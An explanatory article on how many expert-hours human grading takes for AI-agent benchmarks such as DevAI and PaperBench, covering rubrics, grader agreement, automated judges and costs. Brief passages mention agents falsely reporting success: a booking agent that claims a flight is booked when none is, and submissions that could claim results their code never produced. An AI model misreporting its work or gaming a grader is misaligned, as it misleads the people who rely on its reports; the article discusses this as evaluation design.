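# Expert-hour costs of human grading in agent and research-reproduction benchmarks

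## Where expert time goes when an agent's work is graded

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading their output. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring each attempt. On many benchmarks, a short program scores the attempts at almost no cost. Other benchmarks ask for work that no simple program can grade, such as the replication of a research paper or a finished software project, so someone with the right training has to examine it. An expert-hour is one hour of that person's work. Grading a single attempt takes from minutes to tens of hours, and at the upper end the expense can keep researchers from testing a second model.

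### Runs, traces, submissions and rubrics

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so researchers usually repeat each task a few times. The submission is the set of files that the agent hands in at the end of the run. The trace is the step-by-step record of the run, including messages, tool calls and their results. (*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript".) A trace alone is weak evidence of success. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of the trace that the flight is booked, but the database may not contain a reservation.

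A program can grade an agent's work when the end state is checkable. A bug-fixing task, for example, comes with unit tests, which are small programs that call the repaired code and compare its output with the expected output. The submission passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do. Tests are fast and cheap, and they give the same result every time. They work badly when a good answer takes a form the test's writer did not foresee. Anthropic describes a simulated booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 failed the test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the expected one.

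Research is harder to test in this way. Whether a market survey is "comprehensive" depends on who needs it and why, and two experts may disagree. Either a person or an automated judge (a language model or an agent built on one) has to grade such work.

Judges often work from a rubric, a written list or tree of criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research replication, uses trees. The root is the whole task, each branch splits it into smaller requirements, and the smallest items, the leaf criteria, are graded pass or fail. Every item has a weight relative to its siblings, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. For example, a rubric might have two branches, "the code is correct" (weight 2, two equally weighted leaf criteria) and "the results match" (weight 1, three equally weighted leaf criteria). A submission that passes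 one criterion in the first branch and none in the second scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3, or 33%, although it passed only one of the five criteria.

### Four uses of expert time

Someone has to write the tasks and rubrics. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office and professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with an average of 14 years in their occupation to build tasks from their own past work.

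Before any agent sees the tasks, other experts check them for flaws that would otherwise look like the agent's incompetence. This step is called task validation. For example, a task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one particular folder. Validation can take a lot of expert time even when a benchmark uses tests for grading. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) describes how professional developers checked the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best-known case. GDPval's 1,320 tasks went through an average of five human reviews each, or about 6,600 reviews in total.

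A third use is the human baseline, the result that people reach on the same task, for comparison with the agent's. Baselines take a lot of expert time because a person has to do the task instead of reading someone else's attempt at it. Experts did this for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research-engineering tasks. Sometimes the baseline is produced when the task is written. Each GDPval task consists of a request and the finished work of the professional who wrote it, and graders compare that work with the model's output.

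Last comes the grading of each run, which on PaperBench can take an expert tens of hours per attempt.

Builders pay for writing, validation and baselines once. They pay for grading again with every new model, every repeat and every task. As a formula:

> total cost = (fixed hours × hourly rate) + (runs × graders per run × hours per grading × hourly rate)

The number of runs is itself a product: models × tasks × repeats.

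In an invented example, a benchmark has 10 tasks, and experts spend 20 hours on each one for writing, validation and the baseline, for a fixed total of 200 hours. Each model attempts each task 3 times, which makes 30 runs. Two experts each spend 4 hours grading every run, so grading takes 30 × 2 × 4 = 240 hours per model. At $100 an hour, the first model costs $20,000 + $24,000 = $44,000. With a second model, the fixed part stays at $20,000 and grading doubles to $48,000, for a total of $68,000. With ten models, the total is $260,000, and the fixed part has fallen from 45% of the total to 8%.

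For GDPval's published results on 220 tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues took 3 samples from each model per task and had 3 people grade each sample. That is 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model would take about 2,000 expert-hours. The real figure may well be lower, since a grader could rank several pieces of work in one sitting. The OpenAI team lists cost among the benchmark's limitations and offers an automated grader for that reason, but warns that it does not fully replace the experts.

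An automated judge reduces the last term to a computing cost. It also adds to the fixed term, because experts should grade a sample of submissions by hand before anyone trusts the judge. These human grades serve as gold labels, which researchers treat as correct when they test the judge.

### Measuring a judge against gold labels

Suppose a rubric has 100 leaf criteria (the numbers are again invented). The expert passes 20. The automated judge passes 25, including 15 that the expert passed. So the judge wrongly passed 10 criteria, wrongly failed 5, and matched the expert on the other 85.

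| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that match the gold labels | 85 ÷ 100 = 0.85 |
| Precision | Of the criteria the judge passed, the share the expert also passed | 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Of the criteria the expert passed, the share the judge also passed | 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.90 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67 |

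Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when most verdicts are the same, and weak agents fail most criteria. In this example, a judge that failed every criterion would have an accuracy of 0.80 but a recall of zero. F1 is harder to inflate because it is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

F1 depends on which verdict counts as the positive class and on how the classes are averaged. The 0.67 treats "pass" as the positive class. Treating "fail" as positive gives 0.90 for the same verdicts. A macro-average, the plain mean of the two, gives 0.78, and an average weighted by class size gives 0.86. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a judge that sorted sources into six types has an F1 of 0.75 under one of these averages and 0.81 under the other, and the text leads with 0.81. Macro-averages can also be taken over papers, as in PaperBench, where a paper with a short rubric then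 counts as much as a paper with a long one.

### Measuring experts against each other

Accuracy and F1 assume that one set of labels is correct. When two experts grade the same items, neither set can be assumed correct, so the natural measure is the share of items on which they agree. That share can badly mislead. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a labelling task in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two people who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

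Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

> α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The smallest worked example in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) has two observers, Meg and Owen, who each label ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four items, so the observed disagreement is 0.40. They used 14 zeros and 6 ones in total. If two of those 20 labels were drawn at random without replacement, the chance that they differ would be 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.442 = 0.095, which means that Meg and Owen's 60% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

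An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative alpha means the graders disagree systematically, perhaps because one of them misread the instructions. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the usual thresholds, which go back to Krippendorff: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. These thresholds are strict. If Meg and Owen had used zeros and ones about equally often, one disagreement in ten items would have given an alpha of 0.81, and two would have given 0.62. Alpha also works for more than two graders, for ordered scales and for data with gaps, so it suits projects where not everyone grades every item.

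The cut-offs are conventions. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) notes that not all researchers accept them and cites work that finds fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks. An alpha of 0.5 on a hard judgement call may be the best that competent people can do, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to use those judgements as gold labels.

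### Why disagreement limits what a judge can be shown to achieve

Suppose each leaf criterion has a true answer, and an expert finds it 90% of the time, with errors that are independent of everyone else's. Two such experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). An automated judge as accurate as the expert will therefore score 0.82 when tested against one expert's labels. A perfect judge will score 0.90, because it disagrees with the expert wherever the expert is wrong. Except by luck, a judge could score higher than 0.90 only by reproducing the expert's mistakes.

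A machine judge can score higher than the rate at which humans agree with each other, although people often call that rate the ceiling for any machine. In the example, the perfect judge beats it by eight points. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) makes the case with simulations. The limit is on what a test can demonstrate, because nobody can tell a judge's errors from errors in the gold labels by looking at the score alone.

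More graders raise the limit. If three of these 90% experts vote, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect judge would score 0.972. A judge as good as one expert would score about 0.88 instead of 0.82, which is closer to its true accuracy of 0.90 but still below it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows formally that accuracy against pooled human labels can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), for example, four people labelled 168 images, and pairs of them agreed 58% of the time on average. The automated judge matched the majority label 68% of the time. After correcting for chance, it agreed with each person about as well as another person would. But getting better gold labels from three graders takes three times the expert hours of using one.

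Pooling does not correct errors that the experts share. Artstein and Poesio compare such experts to two witnesses with the same prejudice, who can agree completely and both be wrong.

How much the experts agree depends heavily on what the benchmark asks them. GDPval's graders choose between whole pieces of professional work, partly on style and layout, and agree with each other 71% of the time. The automated grader agrees with them 66% of the time, only five points less. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark that also covers professional tasks, graders check single criteria, such as whether a computed value falls within a tolerance. Humans there agree on 99.8% of verdicts, and the automated judge agrees with the human majority on 96.2%. Because the human labels are so consistent, nearly all of the judge's disagreements with them are probably its own errors. However, the experts saw only criteria that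 the researchers had filtered for factual, quantitative and structural requirements, so the 99.8% is not an estimate of how often two professionals would agree that a report is good.

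## DevAI: three experts grade coding agents in 86.5 hours

DevAI is a benchmark of 55 small AI-development tasks, such as building a program that recognises emotions in speech or forecasting sales for a chain of shops. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), along with an automated judge that is itself an agent. They needed gold labels to test the judge, so three of them graded every run by hand and reported their hours.

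Each task has a short request and a list of requirements (365 across all tasks), which a grader marks as satisfied or unsatisfied. In the speech task, for example, the model's code has to be in `src/model.py` and the recognition accuracy has to be in a particular text file. Some requirements depend on others (there is no accuracy to save without a working model), so DevAI has one score that takes prerequisites into account and one that ignores them. The tasks also list 125 optional "preferences" for vaguer qualities, but the evaluators graded only the requirements. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises DevAI for checking execution and output format without fully assessing the engineering. The criticism is fair, and these limited checks also help explain why the grading went quickly.

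The evaluators graded three open-source agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Each agent attempted all 55 tasks, for a total of 165 runs, and each evaluator had to give 3 × 365 = 1,095 verdicts.

### Seven minutes per run

All three evaluators had more than five years of experience in AI research and development. They talked through the basic standards beforehand but worked from minimal instructions, because Zhuge and colleagues wanted to capture the biases of ordinary human grading. The first round took them 16.5, 19.5 and 22.0 hours, or 58 hours in total:

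> 58 × 60 minutes ÷ (3 evaluators × 165 runs) = 7.0 minutes per evaluator per run

The fastest evaluator averaged 6 minutes per run and the slowest 8. Per requirement, the average is 64 seconds.

That is very fast for expert review, but the evaluators had little code to read. GPT-Pilot saved an average of 273 lines of code per task, OpenHands 97 and MetaGPT only 11. Two of the evaluators also judged the code without running it. Current agents can write much larger programs, so seven minutes is a poor estimate of how long grading their work would take.

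The evaluators then met for 9.5 hours to settle their disagreements. For three people, that added 28.5 expert-hours and brought the total to 86.5, or 31 expert-minutes per run. By their consensus, GPT-Pilot satisfied 44.8% of the requirements, OpenHands 42.9% and MetaGPT 22.1%. Taking prerequisites into account lowers the scores to 29.0%, 28.7% and 6.6%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each fully completed one of the 55 tasks, and MetaGPT completed none.

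### What the discussion changed

In the first round, any two evaluators disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. Some disagreements came from carelessness, such as missing an error message in the trace, but the evaluators had also made up different rules. One, pseudonym 38bb, ran the code where possible. Another, cn9o, read requirements literally, "eyeballed" the code and rejected placeholder data paths, which GPT-Pilot used a lot. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of these disagreements for very little money.

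Evaluator 38bb agreed with the consensus on 90% to 93% of requirements, depending on the system, evaluator 231a on 87% to 92%, and evaluator cn9o on 76% to 83%. A simple majority vote of the three agreed with the consensus on 94% to 95%.

Zhuge and colleagues treated unanimous verdicts as settled, so in the second round the evaluators discussed only requirements on which they had split two to one. If the consensus upheld the majority, one evaluator was wrong, and if it overturned the majority, two were. The share of split verdicts can therefore be estimated as the sum of the three individual error rates minus the error rate of the majority vote. For GPT-Pilot this gives 9.0 + 23.8 + 12.6 − 6.0, or about 39%. Across all three systems it is about 35%, or some 380 of the 1,095 requirements.

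The consensus overturned the majority on only about 61 of those. The second round took a third of all the expert time and changed 5.6% of the verdicts, at about 28 expert-minutes per change. In the first round, three independent verdicts on a requirement took about three expert-minutes in total.

The discussion was probably not worth the time for a rough comparison of agents, since some of the changes would have cancelled out. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands were less than two points apart, though, so it could in principle have determined which of them ranked higher. The discussion is easier to justify for gold labels. The agent judge's verdicts differ from the consensus on 8% to 13% of requirements when it has the trace, so an extra 5% or 6% of wrong labels would have made that comparison much less precise.

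All this assumes that the consensus is closer to the truth than the majority vote. But a group can settle on the view of its most persuasive member, and Zhuge and colleagues accept that some errors probably remain. For the conference version of *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), they recruited ten more experts to grade seven randomly chosen tasks. The majority of the ten agreed with the consensus on 95.2% of verdicts and with the original three-person majority on 97.7%. With only seven tasks, this gap is a few verdicts at most. Still, the check supports a majority vote of three experts at least as much as it supports the consensus they reached through 28.5 hours of discussion.

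### How the agent judge gathers evidence

A plain model judge receives the requirement and the agent's output in a single prompt and answers from that. The agent judge first selects the relevant evidence, in five steps:

1. It builds a map of the project's files and how they depend on each other.
2. A language model picks up to five files that bear on the requirement.
3. The judge opens those files. It can read 33 formats, including images and video.
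4. If the trace is available, the judge extracts the most recent steps that involved those files, along with any error messages.
5. A language model receives this evidence and answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", with a short justification.

None of these steps runs the submitted code. Without the trace, the judge has to infer from the files whether the program worked.

Zhuge and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured agreement with the consensus on the OpenHands runs. The final question alone gave 65.0%. Adding the project map raised this to 76.0%, reading files to 82.2%, and picking out the relevant files to 90.4%. The team dropped three other components that made things worse. A memory of earlier verdicts, meant to help with linked requirements, let one mistake lead to another. A code search tool added noise, perhaps because the projects were too small to need searching,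 and a planning component was unstable. The team used the same labels to choose the design and to report the judge's accuracy, so the reported figures are probably a little high.

### Agreement with the consensus

The table shows the share of requirements on which each judge matched the consensus. The bottom row is calculated from the consensus scores.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
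|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model judge, files only | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Plain model judge, files and trace | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent judge, files only | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agent judge, files and trace | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| Average single evaluator | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Best single evaluator | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Majority vote of three evaluators | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
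| Failing every requirement | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

The plain judge grades poorly. On OpenHands without the trace, it does barely better than marking everything as failed, and on MetaGPT with the trace it does worse than that.

The agent judge with the trace beat the average evaluator on all three systems. This is an achievement, especially since the evaluators had helped to write the consensus and the judge had not. But cn9o lowered the human average a lot. The best evaluator still beat the judge on two of the three systems, and the majority vote beat it on all three.

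Zhuge and colleagues also report a "judge shift", the difference between the judge's total score for a system and the consensus score. For OpenHands without the trace, it is only 0.27 percentage points (42.62% against 42.89%). But the judge disagreed with the consensus on almost 10% of the requirements, and its mistakes in the two directions cancelled out. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of agent judges, mistakenly presents 0.3% as the share of verdicts on which the agent judge disagreed with the human majority, which makes the judge's error rate look about thirty times lower than it was.

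Grading errors affect whole-task scores more, because a few wrong passes can turn a failed task into a completed one. With access to the trace, the agent judge counted three tasks as completed by GPT-Pilot, while the experts' consensus was one.

### The cost at $15 and at $100 an hour

Zhuge and colleagues put the cost of the human grading at $1,297.50, using a minimum wage of $15 an hour. They note that this assumes an AI expert would work for $15 an hour, which is almost certainly untrue. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost $8,650.

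| Grading of all 165 runs | Time | Cost at $15 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator (average) | 19.3 hours | $290 | $1,933 |
| Three evaluators, no discussion | 58 hours | $870 | $5,800 |
| Three evaluators with discussion | 86.5 hours | $1,297.50 | $8,650 |
| Agent judge | 118 minutes of computing | $30.58 | $30.58 |

The judge costs 2.4% as much as human grading at $15 an hour and 0.35% as much at $100, so the case for automation doesn't depend on the choice of wage. The wage does affect how much of the total budget goes to grading. Running the three agents on all the tasks cost about $632, and human grading cost twice that at $15 an hour and almost 14 times that at $100.

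The plain judge was much faster than the agent judge, taking 11 minutes, but it cost $29.63, only a dollar less, because its prompt contained unfiltered material.

The judge's $30.58 cost excludes the 86.5 expert-hours spent checking whether the judge worked, so the savings start with the fourth system. Grading that system by hand would take about 29 more expert-hours, or $2,883 at the higher rate, while the judge would cost about $10. The savings hold only if the judge is as accurate on the new system as on the first three.

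DevAI's own results give some reason for doubt. Without the trace, the agent judge overrated GPT-Pilot by 8.2 points but was almost exactly right about OpenHands, which widened the gap between them from 1.9 points to 10.4. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines this problem on three other benchmarks. On two of them, the error rates of all seven available judges varied with the agent being graded. On the third, this was true of five of the 14 judges. In one comparison, a judge confidently chose the worse agent.

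### Newer evidence on agent judges

The DevAI results date from 2024, and later findings are mixed. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests judges on 155 tasks and 516 traces, the agent judge consistently beats plain model judges. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five agent judges with three ordinary reasoning models trained to evaluate answers and found no uniform advantage. On JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the correct one of two responses, the best agent judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary model 67.7%. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a judge comparing two fixed responses often has everything it needs in the prompt and so benefits less from being able to look for evidence.

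*Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of the DevAI result. It evaluated AI characters in a simulated family of five on 32 criteria, such as whether a character who is asked for a coffee fetches it or gives a reason for refusing. An "offline" agent judge, which could search the log of a finished session and reread events, matched the human labels only 40% of the time. A plain model judge matched them 33% of the time. Both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a far newer model than any available for DevAI.

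The main cause was missing evidence. For example, a judge can't grade how a character responds to an insult if the session contains no insults. The offline agent judge gave a pass or fail in only 54% of cases and otherwise answered "insufficient", which counted as a mismatch. Ryu and colleagues report that it matched 104 of the 258 human pass-or-fail labels (40%). Since it gave only about 155 verdicts, roughly two thirds or more of them must have matched the human labels, which is much better than 40% but probably still below the DevAI figures.

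Ryu and colleagues then made the judge a family member in the simulation, so it could provoke the situations it needed to see. This "online" judge gave a verdict in 92% of cases and matched the human labels 70% of the time. It identified 60% of the failures, compared with 32% for the offline agent judge and 8% for the plain one. It was still weak on memory criteria, matching only a third of the labels, because the evidence was scattered across long histories.

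DevAI's requirements suit an agent judge unusually well. Most of them name a file, so the judge can check it directly, and a missing file shows that the requirement wasn't met. An agreement rate of around 90% under those conditions is weak evidence of how well a judge would grade criteria about behaviour over time. The time savings are also smaller in the family simulation, where a designer needs about an hour of focused work to check all 32 criteria, or just under two minutes each, and the online judge takes about 21 minutes.

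## PaperBench: the hours needed to grade one replication attempt

A PaperBench task has hundreds of requirements, and the lowest published estimate for grading a single attempt is 12 hours. By comparison, a DevAI task has six or seven requirements, which an evaluator can check in a few minutes.

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from 20 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose for Spotlight and Oral presentations in 2024. An agent receives a paper, plus an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify ambiguities, and must replicate the experiments from scratch. It may browse the web, but it may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication, and it doesn't see the rubric. The OpenAI team estimates that a human expert would need at least several days to replicate each paper. They excluded papers that require several machines, closed models such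 as GPT-4, or new data from human participants, so graders assess only code and its output.

### The reproduction step

The submission is a code repository with a script called `reproduce.sh`, which has to run all the experiments. After the agent finishes, PaperBench copies the submission to a fresh virtual machine with a GPU and runs the script. The script produces a log and any results files, tables or plots, and the grader marks the submission together with this new output. Without this separate run, an agent could get credit for numbers that its code never produced.

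The step also saves expert time, because graders can read a log instead of installing and running the code. PaperBench allowed the scripts up to 12 hours, but agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. That is very short for the experiments in a machine-learning paper, so most of these submissions probably attempted only a small part of the work.

### Three types of leaf criteria

The leaf criteria in PaperBench's rubric trees come in three types. The totals below are sums over the 20 rubrics.

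| Type | What the grader decides | Main evidence | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Does the source code contain a correct implementation? | Source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did this step run successfully? | Source code and log | 4,076 |
| Result Match | Does the output agree with the paper's result? | Log and output files | 566 |

The two types of criteria other than Result Match give partial credit. Result Match criteria would be enough in principle, since replicating a paper means matching its results, but if they were the only criteria, an agent with mostly correct code and one fatal bug would score zero, the same as an agent that wrote nothing.

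The criteria are very specific. For example, the rubric for one reinforcement-learning paper requires the code to assign each reward to one of 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. An expert who knows the paper can check this quickly once they find the right file, but finding the file may take longer than the check.

The instructions for agents include a toy paper whose only result is that a Python script finds three r's in "strawberry". Suppose the paper also counts the r's in "blueberry", and the rubric weights the strawberry experiment 3 and the blueberry experiment 1. Each experiment has criteria for Code Development (weight 1), Execution (weight 1) and Result Match (weight 2). An agent writes correct code for both words, but its `reproduce.sh` runs only the blueberry count, which correctly gives 2.

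> strawberry: (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = 25%
>
> blueberry: (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1) ÷ 4 = 100%
>
> whole paper: (3 × 25% + 1 × 100%) ÷ 4 = 44%

The submission passes four of the six criteria but scores only 44%, because the two it fails carry the most weight. The weights affect the score but not the amount of grading, so an expert must grade every criterion in the blueberry experiment even though that experiment is worth only a quarter of the score.

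### Three figures for the grading time

Starace and colleagues give three figures for how long human grading takes:

- In preliminary experiments, grading one attempt took an expert "tens of hours".
- When they wrote the rubrics, they kept splitting criteria until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes.
- In a chart that compares the cost of human and automated grading, they assume 12 hours per paper at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour.

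These figures can be compared using the number of criteria per paper. PaperBench's 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaf criteria in total, or about 416 per paper. At 15 minutes per criterion, grading an average paper would take 104 hours. Grading it in 12 hours would allow 1.7 minutes per criterion, and grading it in "tens of hours", if that means 20 to 40, would allow about 3 to 6 minutes.

The 104 hours is an upper limit, because 15 minutes is the most that any one criterion should take, and many will take far less. So the first two figures are compatible. The 12 hours is harder to reconcile with "tens of hours", and PaperBench doesn't explain where it comes from. It may be deliberately low. The chart uses it to show that an automated judge is cheaper than an expert, and since PaperBench's preferred judge costs about $66 per paper, that conclusion would hold even if an expert needed only one hour.

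The paper doesn't include a timing log of the human grading, the number of graders, the hours spent on each attempt or the number of attempts in the preliminary experiments. All three figures are therefore rough, and the 12 hours is an assumption that readers could easily mistake for a measurement.

The 12-hour estimate works out to 104 seconds per criterion for code that is supposed to replicate a research paper. DevAI's evaluators averaged 64 seconds per requirement, but this is only a rough comparison because they graded much smaller programs. The estimate seems optimistic for a careful grader, though not absurd. It is about 100 times what a DevAI evaluator needed per attempt, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of criteria (416 against fewer than seven).

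### Long rubrics and strong submissions

Rubrics average 416 leaf criteria but range from 69, for a paper on generative models, to 1,963, for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations.

| Rubric | Leaf criteria | Hours at 15 minutes each | Time per criterion if grading takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 69 | 17 | 10.4 minutes |
| Median | 192 | 48 | 3.8 minutes |
| Mean | 416 | 104 | 1.7 minutes |
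| Longest | 1,963 | 491 | 22 seconds |

For a typical paper, 12 hours is more reasonable than the mean number of criteria suggests, because half of the rubrics have fewer than 180 criteria and the five longest contain 65% of the total. But 12 hours can't be right for every paper. The estimate applies to the attempts that the team graded by hand to test its automated judge. These covered only five papers, which may not be typical of the benchmark. One of the five has 361 criteria, so 12 hours would allow two minutes for each.

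The longest rubric also takes less work to grade than its 1,963 criteria suggest. Of these, 1,815 are Execution criteria, and many of them probably check the same step under different settings. A grader can fail all of those at once if the log shows that the script crashed before the first experiment, and can pass them nearly as quickly if it shows a complete loop over the settings.

PaperBench's main score is a plain average over papers, so each paper counts for 5% regardless of the length of its rubric. The longest rubric accounts for 24% of the verdicts. A team on a limited budget could drop that paper and save up to a quarter of the grading, though the benchmark would be slightly less representative.

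The quality of the submission probably matters just as much. A submission without a `reproduce.sh` automatically fails every Execution and Result Match criterion, which make up 56% of the total. Even with a script, the agents in the original tests scored at most 7.4% on Execution and 1.4% on Result Match, so a grader could often have dismissed whole branches of the tree after reading the log. A good submission takes longer to grade because the grader has to compare each working experiment with the paper, so human grading would take longer as agents improve. The estimates of "tens of hours" and 12 hours may be for submissions of different quality, but PaperBench doesn't describe the submissions graded in the preliminary experiments.

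### What one evaluation would cost

Starace and colleagues ran each agent three times on each paper, and the scores often varied a lot. In one case, an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini model scored 68%, 54% and 14% in its three runs. Three runs on 20 papers make 60 submissions per model. With a single grader for each submission, the cost is:

| Hours per submission | Basis | Expert-hours per model | Cost at $100 an hour |
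|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The team's cost estimate | 720 | $72,000 |
| 30 | "Tens of hours", taken as 30 | 1,800 | $180,000 |
| 104 | 15 minutes for every criterion | 6,237 | $623,700 |

Even the lowest figure is more than four months of full-time work for one person. The main experiment compared six models, and grading their runs by hand would have taken 4,320 hours and cost $432,000. The team made 646 runs across all its experiments, which at 12 hours each would take about 7,750 hours to grade, or almost four years of work for one expert. Having three people grade every submission, as in DevAI, would triple these hours and costs.

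A 12-hour run with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 in API credits, not counting the GPU. Grading the submission by hand would take an expert as long as the run and cost $1,200, three times the API cost. The ratio is almost the same for DevAI if one evaluator does the grading at $100 an hour ($1,933 for grading and $632 for the runs). The similarity is probably a coincidence, but in both cases a budget that covers only the agents would miss most of the cost.

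PaperBench also has a lighter version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the reproduction step and uses only the Code Development criteria. This leaves an average of 184 criteria per paper. At the same 104 seconds each, an expert would need 5.3 hours instead of 12. The real saving would probably be smaller, because deciding whether code is correct takes more thought than finding a line in a log. It would also vary widely between papers, since the longest rubric shrinks from 1,963 criteria to 126, while another shrinks only from 921 to 872. The lighter version is a weak substitute for the full one, as o1's scores on the two have a correlation of only 0.48.

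### The cost of writing the rubrics

The rubrics took more time than any other part of building PaperBench. Two research engineers drafted each one, and colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. One of the replicated paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. The engineers put the author's clarifications into the addendum. The team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

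Each rubric and its addendum took "many tens of hours" of labour on average, spread over several weeks. If that means 50 hours, the 20 rubrics took about 1,000 hours, or $100,000 at the rate used for grading. Grading one model by hand takes 720 hours, so the rubrics took longer than grading one model but less time than grading two. After six models, the rubrics would account for only 19% of the total expert time. With an automated judge, they would account for nearly all of it, so they are the obvious next thing to automate.

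Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted, so hiring more people is not an easy solution. The writer has to understand the paper deeply, and a mistake in a criterion will penalise agents that did the right thing. The team found o1 excellent at explaining and summarising papers, but it could not produce a reliable rubric on its own, even after a lot of work on the prompts. Reviewing a model's draft is also hard because the rubrics are so complex.

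Those attempts date from early 2025, and some later projects do have models write the rubrics. *AutoSOTA* (2026), a system that replicates published AI methods and tries to improve on them, generates its rubrics automatically because its designers consider expert-written ones a "severe scalability bottleneck". *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to write a rubric for each of 310 tasks from a short set of general instructions. These rubrics are much simpler than PaperBench's, with the judge giving a score between 0 and 1 on each of five broad dimensions, such as whether the experiment tests what the paper describes. A less detailed rubric is easier to write but leaves more to the judge's discretion. The PaperBench team expected this trade-off and suggested that more reliable judges would need less detailed rubrics.

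Using language models to draft rubrics doesn't eliminate the human hours if people still check the drafts properly. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, two language models drafted the rubrics and six experts revised them in two rounds. The experts also simulated partly finished work to test whether the scores made sense. This took about 150 hours, even though the tasks are far simpler than replicating a research paper.

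### Fewer verdicts per expert

Newer research benchmarks mostly avoid asking people for hundreds of verdicts on each attempt. Falck and colleagues made the task smaller by giving an agent 60 minutes to replicate a single figure, which they had removed from the paper. Human experts then rank three or six attempts and justify their ranking. The experts had a PhD or were working on one, and each earned £150 per task, plus bonuses for completing five and eight tasks. Twenty people produced 117 rankings. If each paid task was one ranking, the rankings cost £17,550 before bonuses, or £25 to £50 per attempt. At an assumed wage of £50 an hour, £150 would pay for three hours per ranking, or 30 to 60 minutes per attempt.

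That is a small fraction of PaperBench's $1,200, but a ranking provides less information. It shows which attempts are better, not whether any of them replicated the figure, and rankings from different papers can't be averaged into a score. Rankings are enough to test whether an automated judge picks the same attempts as the experts, which was Falck and colleagues' purpose.

Another way to save time is to choose graders who already know the paper. PaperBench's 15-minute limit doesn't include the time a newly hired expert would need to learn it. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), which covers astrophysics, ten authors each graded three models' attempts to replicate the author's own paper. They scored only how well the agent understood the task, how well it carried it out and whether it cheated. Authors are the best-informed graders, but each paper has only a few, and many will probably decline,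 judging by PaperBench.

Grading fewer items also makes it practical to have several people grade each one. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark for the social and behavioural sciences, had three people with research experience grade 128 checkpoints from agents' replication attempts. The total was 384 verdicts, slightly fewer than one pass through an average PaperBench rubric requires. The graders' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.591, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. PaperBench's criteria are probably more precise than these checkpoints, so its graders may well agree more often. But the 12-hour estimate covers only one person's verdicts, and the cost chart treats that person as perfectly accurate. If PaperBench needed three graders to get reliable labels, the estimate would rise to 36 hours per attempt, back in the "tens of hours".

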